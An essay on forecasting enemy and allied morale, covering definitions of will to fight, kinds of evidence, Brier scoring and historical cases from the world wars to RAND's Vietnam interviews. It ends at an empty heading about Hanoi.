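# Forecasting an adversary's morale: the track record and what it implies for AI

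## What is a forecast of morale, and how is it scored?

Forecasting an adversary's morale means judging in advance whether an enemy's soldiers, commanders and leaders will go on fighting or give up. Armies and intelligence services have tried to do this since at least the First World War. They also forecast the morale of allies, to help decide whom to arm and for how long. Some of their best-known forecasts were badly wrong. In 2021 US agencies expected the Afghan government to outlast the American withdrawal by months, but the Taliban took Kabul before the last American troops had left. In February 2022 the agencies expected Kyiv to fall to Russia within days, but Ukraine kept control of the city.

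Governments can now also put such questions to AI systems, especially language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in words. It is hard to say whether these systems would do better than human analysts without first settling what a forecast of morale predicts and what would count as getting it right.

### Four terms and three levels

Morale is the confidence and willingness of a group to carry on with a hard common task. It differs from good spirits, the everyday sense of the word, because soldiers may hold a trench while miserable or leave it while cheerful. A US Army leadership manual once defined morale as how a soldier feels, "happy, hopeful, confident" and so on. In *Morale and Cohesion in Military Psychiatry*, the military psychologist Frederick Manning objects that the concept adds nothing if it is only another word for mood. He ties it instead to the enthusiasm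 and persistence with which members of a group do what the group exists to do. The historian Jonathan Fennell reaches much the same view in Defence-in-Depth's *They Can't Kill Us All* (2014), arguing that morale explains events in combat only if it means willingness to act as an institution requires.

Cohesion is the set of bonds that keep a unit, army or government acting together under strain. Manning separates the bonds between comrades from the bonds between soldiers and the leaders they see every day, and treats both as causes of morale. Bonds between comrades alone do not guarantee that a unit will fight. In the First World War, many front-line units settled into a tacit "live and let live" arrangement with the enemy troops opposite them, and a close-knit company can also surrender together.

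Resolve is a leadership's or nation's readiness to make sacrifices to reach its aim. RAND (2018), a study of governments at war by the US research institute RAND, grades resolve as strong if it persists whatever happens, conditional if it weakens slowly as the odds worsen or the sacrifices grow, and weak if it collapses quickly.

Will to fight is the broadest of the four terms. *The Will to Fight* (Bills, 2026) defines it in RAND's words as "the disposition and decision to fight, to keep fighting, and to win." The distinction between disposition and decision matters for forecasting because an analyst might find evidence of a disposition before the battle, but soldiers make the decision under fire, and even those strongly disposed to fight may still decide against it.

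These qualities exist at three levels: the soldier and the unit, the army as a whole, and the government and nation behind it. One level can hold while another fails. *Structuring Cultural Analyses* (Connable, 2022) gives the example of South Vietnam's 18th Division, whose performance the senior American commander called "miserable" in 1968. In 1975, as the rest of the South Vietnamese army was collapsing, the division held off a force three times its size near Xuan Loc. In Iraq in 2014, troops in Mosul dropped their weapons and ran from the Islamic State, but the government in Baghdad survived and fought on. Douglas Ollivant complained in War on the Rocks in 2019 that work on battlefield will overlooks political will, which he thinks matters most. A forecast that an adversary will not fight is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level it refers to.

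As of early 2026, the American armed forces had no official joint definition of will to fight, according to Connable's *From the Editor* (2026). *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption* (McIntyre, 2026) traces how the gap arose. The US Army's operations manual listed will to fight as part of a unit's combat value in 1939, and its 1949 successor made destroying the enemy's will an aim of operations. Between 1968 and 1986 the idea dropped out of the manuals. The 1993 edition defined "will" as a disposition to act toward a desired end state. The 2025 edition uses the phrase "will to fight" 18 times but defines it poorly. Allied definitions exist, but they overlap. British doctrine counts group cohesion among the sources of morale and resolve among its signs, while NATO treats morale and cohesion as components of will.

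The lack of an agreed definition of will to fight affects who gets blamed when a forecast fails. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King said that the agencies had overestimated the Afghans' will to fight and underestimated the Ukrainians'. The forecasts he had in mind were about how long the two capitals would stand, which depends on ammunition, air support and the enemy's competence as well as on will. A wrong date for the fall of a city therefore does not by itself show that anyone misjudged will. Unless they agree on a definition, an analyst whose forecast failed can say that will was never the issue, while a critic can say that it was the only issue. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) found that morale and cohesion also lack accepted definitions, and urged the forces to adopt a single definition of will to fight.

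### The evidence

Surveys come closest to measuring morale directly. During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and colleagues questioned men in more than 100 American companies training for the Normandy landings. They compared the answers with each company's later non-battle casualties, meaning all medical losses other than killed and wounded. Manning reports a correlation of −0.33 between morale before the invasion and these losses. The third of rifle companies with the lowest scores lost 62% more men this way than the third with the highest. Morale scores therefore had some predictive value, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in these losses between companies. Forecasters also cannot survey enemy infantry while it is still at the front.

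Letters offer the same kind of insight without the soldiers' cooperation. 1914-1918-online's *Civilian Morale* describes how governments in the First World War opened soldiers' and civilians' mail in bulk to gauge morale. A passage quoted in Reviews in History relies on reports by censors who read tens of thousands of soldiers' letters and noted widespread idealism and readiness for sacrifice. But soldiers may hold back if they know a censor will read their letters.

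Counts of desertion, absence, sickness and self-inflicted wounds record what soldiers do. In *A Statistically Robust Way to 'Measure' Military Morale!* (Second World War Research Group), Fennell tested whether such counts track morale. He took 36 censorship summaries from 1944 and 1945, which British censors had compiled from 1,494,479 letters, and converted their adjectives into a scale from 3 ("excellent") to −3 ("very low"). He compared these scores with the combined rate of sickness, battle exhaustion, desertion, absence and self-inflicted wounds in the British Second Army. The correlation was −0.949, a nearly linear relationship. This result makes Bills's claim that no quantitative method can effectively analyse willingness to fight look too strong. However, it comes from one army in one campaign, and Fennell built the scale himself using the army's own files, which someone assessing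 an adversary may not have. Both series also cover the same period, so the counts measured morale but did not forecast it.

Analysts studying an enemy have no such files, so their counts are guesses. Before the German attack at Verdun in 1916, German intelligence officers mistook French troop rotations for desertions, according to Connable. They also had demoralised French prisoners, but this was weak evidence, since capture would lower almost anyone's spirits. Interrogation can establish what prisoners believe about their leaders, their supplies and the likely end of the war. *Trends in Wehrmacht Morale*, by two Allied intelligence officers, drew on interrogations and concluded that Hitler held the loyalty of more than half of his army until March 1945. Even if that figure is right, it was a poor guide to how long Germany would last, because the Allies were by then overrunning the country.

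Secret listening removes the prisoner's reason to flatter or mislead an interrogator. In September 1939 Britain set up a centre for bugging prisoners' cells, and the Americans later copied the method. According to a history that Shaplin (2012) reproduces, 10,191 German and 563 Italian prisoners passed through such facilities by October 1945, out of roughly a million Germans in British and American hands. The Germans who were bugged were therefore about 1% of German prisoners, and hardly a random sample. Intercepted radio and telephone traffic is similarly appealing because the speakers are talking to their own side. It includes orders, complaints and reports of losses, but a commander who wants more shells has reason to make his situation sound worse than it is.

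Trainers and advisers work closely enough with a partner army to judge its officers, its habits and whether the men turn up. American and NATO trainers had worked with Ukrainian forces for eight years before the 2022 invasion, but the agencies discounted what that experience suggested, according to the Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight*. Trainers also have a reason to rate an army too highly, because a bad report on it reflects badly on their teaching. Exiles know the leaders, factions and grudges inside a regime, but their knowledge starts to go out of date the day they leave, and many of them want a foreign power to act.

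### Secrets and mysteries

All this evidence describes the present or the past, but a forecast concerns a choice that people have yet to make. James Clapper, director of national intelligence under President Obama, explains the difficulty using intelligence officers' old distinction between secrets and mysteries, which the Washington Examiner article describes. A secret is an existing fact that someone could find out, such as last month's desertions, while a mystery is something nobody can yet know. *The Politics of Intelligence*, in Small Wars Journal, adds that mysteries may not be known, "at least not until disaster strikes." Clapper considers will to fight a mystery. Soldiers do not know what they will do, partly because it depends on what the men beside them do.

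The line between secrets and mysteries is not always clean. Before Kabul fell, Taliban commanders had struck deals with local Afghan forces, and the agencies, with few observers left near the front, missed how far this had gone. How the rest of the army would react to the deals was a mystery, but the deals themselves were secrets that better collection might have uncovered, so calling the whole matter unknowable would excuse too much.

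Clapper advises agencies to "heavily caveat" such estimates. He also said that a working group set up in 2022 to find better methods was having little success. His caution is fair, but a caveat in words protects the forecaster more than it informs the reader. Weather forecasters also deal with things nobody can yet know, but they express their uncertainty as a chance of rain, which others can check afterwards.

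Connable raises a different objection, that nobody can measure will to fight in numbers, so analysts should describe it in writing. He made this point about RAND's own models of will, and he may well be right. But analysts can score a forecast without measuring will if it predicts an event that anyone can observe, such as an army still holding the capital on a given date.

### Scoring a probability

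A probability forecast has three parts: an event, a date and a number. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that an army will hold for six months. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. If the army collapses, the analyst scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The table gives the scores for several forecasts.

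| Stated chance that the army holds | Score if it holds | Score if it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a natural baseline for knowing nothing. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Raising a forecast from 60% to 90% more than doubles the penalty for being wrong, from 0.36 to 0.81.

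The rule also rewards honesty. If the true chance that the army holds is *p* and the analyst states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, and the second reflects uncertainty that the analyst cannot change. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% to sound decisive gives 0.33.

One bad score proves little, since a sound 90% forecast still fails one time in ten. A run of forecasts is better evidence because it can show calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten armies a 90% chance of holding, about nine should hold. If nine do, the average Brier score is 0.09. If only five do, it is 0.41, which is much worse than the 0.25 from giving every army a 50% chance.

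A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If three in ten armies collapse in comparable cases (the base rate), an analyst who gives every army a 70% chance of holding is perfectly calibrated. The analyst's average Brier score is 0.21, but the forecasts don't distinguish strong armies from weak ones. A colleague who gave a 90% chance of holding to the seven armies that held and 30% to the three that collapsed would get a better score, 0.034.

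### Forecasts that cannot be scored

Most public estimates of morale contain no number. No outcome contradicts the statement that an army "could hold for months". If the army breaks in a week, the forecaster said only that it could hold, and if it lasts two years, it did hold for months. Readers would also score the statement differently. If the army collapsed within a week, a reader who took "could" to mean 30% would give it a score of 0.09, while one who took it to mean 70% would give it 0.49.

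In June 2021 the US agencies concluded that the Afghan government could collapse as soon as six months after a full American withdrawal, according to OODA Loop's *Afghan Government Could Collapse Six Months After U.S. Withdrawal* (2021). "As soon as" sets an early limit, and critics can fairly fault the agencies for getting it wrong, because Kabul fell on 15 August, about two weeks before the withdrawal was complete. But the wording doesn't show whether the agencies thought a collapse at six months was likely or merely possible. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, proposed in the 1960s that words such as "probable" should stand for fixed numerical ranges, and Connable recommends Kent's vocabulary for judging how a group is disposed to behave.

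Conditional forecasts, which say what will happen if a stated event or policy occurs, are harder to score even when they include numbers. The US threat assessment of April 2021 said that the Afghan government would struggle "if the coalition withdraws support", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Reports Warned of Afghan Defeat*. The coalition did withdraw, so the forecast's condition was met, though it gave no date. Other forecasts had conditions that were never met. In Just Security's *CIA's Former Counterterrorism Chief for the Region*, Douglas London, who held that post, says officials judged that keeping roughly 5,000 troops and most of the bases was more likely than a smaller force to prevent a collapse for one to two years. President Biden kept no troops there, so nobody can check whether that judgement was right.

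London adds that the agency had projected collapse in 30 days, 60 days and 18 months, each for a different "what if". A defender can therefore accurately quote the 30-day projection, and a critic the 18-month one. A fair judge would have to score only the projection whose assumptions matched what the United States actually did.

The forecasting website Metaculus builds that rule into its questions. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes a format in which forecasters give two probabilities for the same event, one if a condition comes true and one if it does not, and only the forecast whose condition matches what happened is scored. In a war, for example, an analyst might give an army an 80% chance of lasting the year if foreign support continues and a 30% chance if it ends. If the support ends and the army collapses, the first forecast is void and the second scores 0.09, so an analyst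 who made only the first would receive no score.

The rule works only if the condition is exact. Foreign support usually includes several things that can stop at different times, such as troops, air strikes, maintenance contractors and money. An analyst who writes "with continued support" without saying which of these must continue can decide after the collapse that the condition had lapsed.

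## How well was morale judged in the two world wars?

During the Battle of the Somme in 1916, British intelligence officers searched German prisoners' clothing and read the diaries and letters they found. The historian Jim Beach writes in an article for the Australian War Memorial that one prisoner or his papers rarely revealed much, but many together gave a useful picture of the German army and sometimes of conditions in Germany. It was harder to use that picture to make forecasts.

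### The Western Front, 1916–1918

Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, relied on John Charteris, his intelligence chief in 1916 and 1917, to judge German morale. A month into the Somme, Haig told London that the Germans would struggle to find men in another six weeks. In June 1917, while pressing for an offensive at Ypres, he told ministers that Germany would exhaust its manpower in about six months if the fighting continued at the same intensity. Charteris's reports, which combined casualty estimates with signs of low spirits among prisoners, supported this optimism. But the German army held at Ypres, and in March 1918 it launched its largest western offensive since 1914.

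George Macdonogh, who ran military intelligence at the War Office in London, doubted that German morale was failing. Haig wrote in his diary in October 1917 that Macdonogh held this view because he was a Catholic, which Haig thought exposed him to "tainted" sources. A committee of statisticians and staff officers tried to estimate how many men Germany had left, but it had to extrapolate from unreliable data and could not settle the question. Politicians who had lost faith in attrition and generals who still believed in it could therefore both keep their views.

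According to a review in Roads to the Great War (2024), Beach's book *Haig's Intelligence* argues that critics have overstated Charteris's failings, but also finds that Haig's intelligence chiefs tended to present events in the best light, sometimes to the point of wishful thinking. James Marshall-Cornwall, who served on the intelligence staff, later recalled that before the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, Charteris dismissed evidence that German divisions had arrived from Russia, because the news might weaken Haig's determination to attack.

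While Charteris was exaggerating a German crisis, the Germans failed to exploit a real French one. In April 1917 an offensive on the Aisne under General Robert Nivelle failed with heavy losses, and French troops began to refuse orders. Men from 54 divisions took part, according to Aspects of History's *The Mutiny of The French Army*, which is consistent with The Independent's estimate of almost half of the army's 113 divisions. Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle, had ringleaders shot but also improved the troops' conditions, and discipline was returning by the end of June.

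Accounts differ on how much the Germans knew. According to the History Learning Site, Erich Ludendorff, who in effect ran the German army, learned of the crisis only on 30 June, when it was nearly over. The site also says that nearly all the trouble was in reserve units, which German soldiers could not see from their trenches. But the German signals specialist Wilhelm Flicke wrote that intercepted messages revealed mutiny in numerous army corps, with whole units deserting to the enemy, and that the German command missed its greatest opportunity. In *Intercept WW1*, coolbert (2019) quotes Flicke's article from the CIA's website.

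Flicke's account is hard to accept in full. If whole French units had crossed the lines, the Germans could have learned of the mutinies by questioning them. Aspects of History reports that German intelligence heard of disorder, so the most likely explanation is that some warnings arrived but nobody grasped the scale of the mutinies in time. It is also unclear whether a German attack would have broken the French. The Independent notes that very few soldiers simply refused to fight, and most were protesting against futile attacks. Soldiers who refuse to attack may still defend their trenches, so even a well-informed German commander might have been wrong to expect a collapse.

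In 1918 British planners made the opposite error and overestimated how long Germany would fight. In July Henry Wilson, the professional head of the British army, expected the decisive effort to come in the summer of 1919, and Winston Churchill, then minister of munitions, was ordering weapons for that June. The German government signed an armistice on 11 November 1918. Preparing for a longer war was sensible, since a surplus of shells would do less harm than a shortage. But the planners also expected the war to last, even though Germans had been surrendering in large groups since 8 August, when the Allies attacked near Amiens.

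Haig was right in 1918, when he told Churchill on 21 August that the Allies should do their utmost to win that autumn. But he had also been hopeful in 1916 and 1917, when Germany did not collapse. If he had given an 80% chance of a German collapse on each of the three occasions, his average Brier score would have been 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%.

Historians still disagree about how the German army collapsed in 1918. Wilhelm Deist described a "covert strike" in which huge numbers of German soldiers avoided the front. Alexander Watson, in *Enduring the Great War* (2008), argued that exhausted units mostly surrendered under their officers' leadership. If Watson is right, counting deserters would have given only a partial warning.

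### The Soviet Union, 1941

On 21 June 1941, the evening before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Churchill told his dinner guests that Russia would "assuredly be defeated" (Lytton, 2012, *In the House of Rimmon*). Noel Mason-MacFarlane, the general who led the British military mission to Moscow, reportedly doubted that the Russians would last three weeks. American army intelligence was only slightly more hopeful. On 11 July its chief, Miles, wrote in *Strategic Estimate of the Situation* (1941) that the most to expect was that the Soviet Union would "remain in being in her distant fastnesses". He thought Germany would be free to strike elsewhere after the autumn.

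The Germans shared this confidence. In early July Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, pronounced the campaign essentially won. On 4 July the British military attaché in Ankara reported hearing that the German embassy had originally expected German troops to reach Moscow in three weeks and the campaign to take six to eight weeks, but was now talking of at least three months.

The fall of France a year earlier shaped British expectations of the Soviet Union. Lord Beaverbrook, the minister of supply, asked the Soviet ambassador whether his country would really fight, or whether "the same thing" would happen as in France. The Soviets gave little information that could answer him. Their defence minister, Marshal Timoshenko, was "almost boastfully confident" when he met Mason-MacFarlane, who suspected Timoshenko was living in "a fool's paradise". Other Soviet officers asked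 for 6,000 aircraft. An ally that needs weapons benefits from sounding determined whatever the facts, so its statements are weak evidence of resolve.

Lytton explains that the British wanted proof that the Soviets would keep fighting before sending substantial aid, but also believed that Soviet will depended partly on that aid. A prediction of quick collapse could therefore help cause one, by justifying a decision to send nothing.

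British officials changed their views as evidence arrived from the battlefield. Britain was reading German radio traffic, and by 28 June Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was noting that the Germans were "not having it all their own way". On 7 July his colleague Reginald Leeper warned that estimates of Soviet resistance might need revision. He argued that German tactics relied on quick victory and that the Soviet Union, as totalitarian a state as Germany, had already accepted the demands of total war. By the end of July, British decision-makers increasingly expected a long fight, though on 1 August planners still allowed that Germany might, if everything went its way, begin withdrawing forces by the end of the month.

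Halder took longer to admit his mistake. On 11 August he wrote in his diary that the Germans had "underestimated the Russian colossus". They had expected about 200 Soviet divisions but had already counted 360, according to figures quoted by the historian Geoffrey Megargee. Halder complained that although the new divisions were often badly led and poorly armed, the Russians put up another dozen whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen. In a conversation that summer recorded by the U.S. State Department, Stalin gave a lower count of 240 divisions at the front and 20 in reserve, and said that he could have 350 under arms by May 1942. The German total may have included divisions already destroyed.

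Western forecasters misjudged Soviet morale, and they also badly underestimated how many men and weapons the state could raise. They doubted that the Soviet economy could function under the strain of the war. They had some reason for their low opinion of the troops, since about three million Soviet soldiers had surrendered by the end of 1941. But the government kept control and replaced them. Stalin also wanted as many divisions as possible to meet the enemy, because he thought this would raise morale by teaching the men that Germans "can be killed and are not supermen".

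### Bombing and German civilians

On 18 July 1941 Miles looked ahead to a Europe in which the morale of Germany and its allies would be generally low and war-weariness rife. It was tempting to assume that a people in that state would stop supporting the war, and British bombing policy came to rest partly on this idea. On 30 March 1942 Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, sent him a minute with a calculation:

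- A bomber would fly about 14 missions with three tons of bombs each, dropping about 40 tons in its lifetime.
- Each ton that fell on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless, or 4,000 to 8,000 people per bomber.
- If half the bombs from 10,000 bombers fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, about a third of all Germans would lose their homes.

Lindemann had little doubt that destroying people's homes would break their spirit. He said research on raids on Birmingham and Hull showed that people minded losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. But the researchers, led by Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, found no panic in either town. The scientists Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett thought Lindemann had overestimated the likely destruction several times over.

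The United States Strategic Bombing Survey tested the claim about morale after the war. For *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), interviewers questioned 3,711 German civilians in June and July 1945. They lived in 34 towns in the American, British and French occupation zones, ranging from unbombed places to cities that had received almost 50,000 tons of bombs. Some respondents answered direct questions about air raids. Others answered general questions about the war, with bombing raised only at the end. The table gives results from the second group.

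| Bombing of the town | Average tons dropped | Willing to surrender unconditionally | High morale | Believed leaders wanted what was best for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| Light | 500 | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Medium | 6,100 | 59% | 42% | 44% |
| Heavy | 30,000 | 59% | 44% | 48% |

Bombing lowered morale, but the effect soon levelled off. Heavily bombed towns received about five times as many bombs as moderately bombed ones, yet people there were no more willing to surrender, and slightly more of them trusted their leaders. In undamaged cities 59% of people had high morale, compared with 44% in cities that had lost up to a fifth of their buildings, and greater destruction brought little further change.

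The United States Strategic Bombing Survey offers two explanations for this levelling off. The most demoralised people tended to leave heavily bombed cities, which raised average morale among those who stayed. Heavy raids also produced apathy, which made people easier for the regime to control. The survey found little support for the belief that bombing stiffens resistance. People tended to direct their anger at the Nazi leadership, and about half of the respondents did not blame the Allies for the raids.

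The interviews also contradict Lindemann's claim about houses and relatives. Morale was high among 59% of people whom the raids had not affected personally, 53% of those who had suffered only property damage, and 35% of the worst-affected group, who were mainly people who had been injured or had a casualty in the immediate family. Many in that last group had also lost property, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bereavement, but it is still clear evidence that housing was not the most sensitive target.

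Allied bombing never fully met the condition in Lindemann's forecast. It destroyed almost 1.9 million homes, about a tenth of the German total, and made about 1.4 million more temporarily uninhabitable. But some cities in the sample had lost 60–80% of their buildings, and morale there was about the same as in cities with far less damage. This weakens the possible defence that the Allies never tested his plan at full strength.

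Low morale was widespread but did not end the war. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, but it went on for another 16 months. Psychologists and social scientists who read 500 of the interviews judged that 17% of respondents had low morale at the start of the war and 78% at the end.

Most Germans kept going to work during the bombing, though less reliably than before. German armaments plants lost about 15% of planned hours in September 1944, and raids directly caused less than a third of that loss. At 11 British war plants during the Blitz, the rate was 7.4%. At the Ford plant in Cologne, a heavily bombed city, lost hours rose from 17.6% in 1942 to 28% in 1944, although bombs had barely touched the plant. But absence was already a problem before the raids. In March 1941, when Bavaria had seen almost no bombing, a large Munich firm reported that 15%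 of its workers were away at any time. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on the European war concluded that Germans worked efficiently as long as they had the physical means of production.

Fear helps explain the gap between what people felt and what they did. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one in 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey also credits German obedience and habits of hard work. That explanation is weaker, because interviews with Germans alone cannot show that they were unusual, and British workers had also kept working under bombing.

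The people in these interviews were speaking after defeat to representatives of an occupying army, and they had good reason to distance themselves from the Nazis. Their memories were also unreliable. In one set of answers, 77% said they had given up on victory by January 1944, but in the other, 43% said they lost hope when the raids did not stop, and most of the bombing came after that date. The researchers therefore trusted comparisons between towns more than the percentages. These comparisons understate the total effect of bombing, because people in unbombed towns heard the stories and feared they would be next. Captured letters and the regime's secret morale reports from the war years broadly agree with the interviews.

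Better evidence was available during the war. Pilot studies of prisoners, foreign workers and captured letters showed that researchers could measure the effects of different kinds of bombing. According to the survey, the Allied command neither tried to obtain such measurements nor used the preliminary results it had.

### A better forecast that officials set aside

In the war against Japan, an American team did use such methods. The Foreign Morale Analysis Division, which served the Office of War Information and the War Department, began work in 1944 under the psychiatrist Alexander Leighton. Its anthropologists, sociologists and Japanese American analysts studied prisoner interrogations, captured diaries and letters, newspapers and radio broadcasts to learn what held Japanese morale together and which parts were weakening. In the first half of 1945 they reported that morale on the Japanese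 home front was deteriorating. They also found that devotion to the emperor remained strong, and advised against attacking him in propaganda.

Postwar interviews with about 3,000 Japanese civilians supported the finding on morale. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on the Pacific war found that 10% of Japanese thought victory impossible in December 1944. The share rose to 19% by March 1945, 46% by June and 68% just before the surrender in August. 64% said they had at some point felt personally unable to go on.

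The check was not fully independent, because Leighton himself worked on the survey in Japan. It also confirmed a judgement about civilians, whereas a small group of leaders made the decision to surrender. They did so after two atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war, so the interviews cannot show when Japan would have surrendered without those events. The survey's directors still concluded that it would certainly have done so before the end of 1945, an untestable claim that historians have disputed ever since.

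Leighton described his team's frustrations in *Human Relations in a Changing World* (1949). Many officials believed that the Japanese would fight to the last man, and the battles for Iwo Jima and Okinawa seemed to prove them right. Soldiers who refused to surrender were vivid evidence, while reports of weary civilians came from a small office without the backing of a military command. Leighton concluded that officials tended to use social science to justify decisions they had already made, as a drunk uses a lamppost for support rather than for light. The officials also had a reasonable worry, since many people could have died if they had planned an invasion expecting weak resistance and the team was wrong.

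### Predicting how soldiers will fight

The Japanese case tested one forecast about one country, whereas Samuel Stouffer's surveys before the Normandy landings, published in *The American Soldier* (1949), covered many units. The surveys were a fair test because the researchers recorded soldiers' attitudes before anyone knew the outcome and compared them with non-battle losses, which did not depend on the researchers' judgement. In another comparison, they questioned men in training and later collected ratings of the same men's performance in combat. Men who had been more confident and more willing to fight tended to get better ratings, but there were many exceptions.

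These results support a modest forecast that ranks units by risk. They are of little use for predicting collapse, because the companies in the Normandy study differed in how many men they lost to sickness and exhaustion, not in whether they went on fighting. Leadership, weather and terrain could also affect those losses.

It was harder to explain why German soldiers fought on so long after the war was lost. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, two sociologists who had worked in Allied psychological warfare, gave an influential answer in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948). Drawing on interrogations, opinion polls of prisoners and captured documents, they argued that most men fought for their primary group, the few comrades with whom they ate, slept and faced danger. A committed Nazi minority strengthened the others' resolve, but political belief mattered less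 to the ordinary soldier. Men were likely to desert or surrender when they had never fitted into the group, or when casualties and hasty reorganisation had broken it up. On this view, forecasters should pay less attention to whether soldiers expect to win and more to whether their squads are still intact.

The historian Omer Bartov raised the best-known objection to Shils and Janowitz in *Hitler's Army* (1991). He argued that losses on the Eastern Front were too heavy for primary groups to last, yet the units there kept fighting, which he attributed to Nazi indoctrination and savage discipline, including thousands of executions. Shils and Janowitz relied largely on prisoners taken in the west in 1944 and 1945, so they may have generalised from the front where surrender was safest. Christoph Rass complicated Bartov's case by studying a German infantry division that fought in the east. He found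 that the army tried to send replacements from the same region and return recovered men to their old units, which helped preserve some of the bonds within primary groups.

The bombing interviews give Bartov some support. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that among German civilians, who were not bound to a squad, Nazi belief and a personal stake in victory did the most to sustain the determination to hold out. Bombing frightened convinced Nazis too, but did not necessarily make them willing to give up.

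## How well was morale judged from Vietnam to Mosul?

Shils and Janowitz's explanation of why German soldiers kept fighting came only after Germany's defeat. During the Vietnam War, American officials asked the same question about the Viet Cong, the Communist-led insurgents fighting the US-backed government of South Vietnam, while they could still act on the answer. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, wanted to know who the Viet Cong were and "what makes them tick". In 1964 the Pentagon gave the question to RAND.

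### Three readings of Viet Cong morale

South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, kept American researchers away from captured insurgents until his overthrow in November 1963. RAND's Viet Cong Motivation and Morale project began interviewing them in July 1964. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965) drew on 145 interviews. About two-thirds were with southern prisoners, many of whom had moved to North Vietnam after 1954 and later returned to fight. Another 21% were with defectors, and only four of the people interviewed were northerners. The team had planned a statistical analysis but decided that the data did not suit one, and turned to long, open-ended conversations.

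They found that the core of the movement was men over 30 who had fought the French and saw the new war as a continuation of the old one. Younger recruits had joined for reasons such as injustice in their villages, poor prospects or a wish to avoid the government's draft. Three-man cells and regular sessions of criticism and self-criticism kept units together. Food was short, but morale generally seemed to be rising. Most defectors had left because they could not bear the hardship or the separation from their families, and many felt guilty about leaving. Most interviewees expected a long war that would end with the gradual exhaustion of their enemy, which is roughly how the American part of the war ended.

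The team concluded that captives could represent men who were still fighting. The researchers could predict a prisoner's political views fairly reliably from his rank, length of service and time spent in the North. But they could check these predictions only against other captives and defectors. The sample included only four northerners, so they could also say little about the North Vietnamese army, which later took over much of the fighting.

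The researchers briefed American commanders in Saigon in December 1964 and officials in Washington the next month. *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) discusses a history of RAND's Vietnam work by Elliott, one of its interviewers. According to that history, the team told officials that bombing and shelling were driving peasants towards the Viet Cong, who amounted to an alternative government in much of the countryside. William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked whether the Viet Cong believed in God. His staff objected that the findings made no sense given American strategy. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, recalled telling his superior John McNaughton that they had "signed up with the wrong side", the one that would lose. McNaughton agreed. The report circulated in March 1965, when American ground combat troops began landing.

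Some of RAND's managers wanted findings that officials could act on. Guy Pauker, one of the report's three authors, suggested studying what the insurgents feared instead of what drove them. Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, skimmed the existing interviews on a short visit and concluded that the Viet Cong feared American air power above all. After some months of his own research, he reported that he had found no case in which someone joined the insurgency directly because of bombing or shelling. He thought that most villagers were neutral, would cooperate with whoever controlled their area, and blamed the Viet Cong for attracting the bombs. *Some Impressions of Viet Cong Vulnerabilities* (Gouré and Thomson, 1965) discussed how psychological warfare might exploit the weaknesses that prisoners and defectors described.

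Gouré's findings only partly contradicted the first team's. Soldiers can dread bombers and still fight, just as frightened German civilians had kept working. Gouré's mistake was to treat evidence of fear as evidence that the insurgency would weaken. His point about recruitment was also narrower than it sounded, because a villager angry about shelling might shelter insurgents without joining them, or might join later for several reasons. Arthur Dommen, a reporter for the Los Angeles Times, asked why the Viet Cong kept growing if the bombing was working.

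RAND then recruited Konrad Kellen, who had served in US Army intelligence, to review the evidence. Like the first team, he looked for the sources of the insurgents' strength. In September 1966 he asked Gouré whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the Viet Cong when bombed. His later work included *Conversations with enemy soldiers in late 1968/early 1969* (Kellen, 1970). *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) reports that Kellen found few defectors and no cases of whole units surrendering in his studies, and thought the soldiers' morale so "self-resurrecting" that he could not see how anyone could break it.

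Of the competing readings, Gouré's reached policymakers by far the most easily. RAND's Vietnam research budget rose from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. Gouré briefed McNamara regularly and also briefed Congress and the press. The presidential adviser Walt Rostow used his findings in optimistic speeches for President Johnson. Even Westmoreland found Gouré's optimism a bit extreme. A RAND manager sent to Saigon judged Gouré's methods shabby, and RAND withdrew Gouré from Vietnam in April 1967. *Inducements and Deterrents to Defection* (Gouré, 1968) analysed the motives of 125 defectors and found that personal hardship came first and fear of being killed second. Its emphasis on hardship was close to what the first team had reported.

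The project eventually produced about 2,400 interviews. In a foreword to the released reports, RAND (1975) acknowledged "substantive disagreement" among its researchers, whose views had very different implications for American operations. The disagreement came largely from the questions the researchers had chosen to ask, so more interviews could not settle it. Accuracy did not decide which work got attention, either. In 1966 David Mozingo of RAND wrote a paper anticipating that North Vietnam could launch an offensive in the South. Reviewers held it up, and Mozingo suspected that they did not want it released. RAND published it after the Communists' Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968.

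### How long would Hanoi persist?

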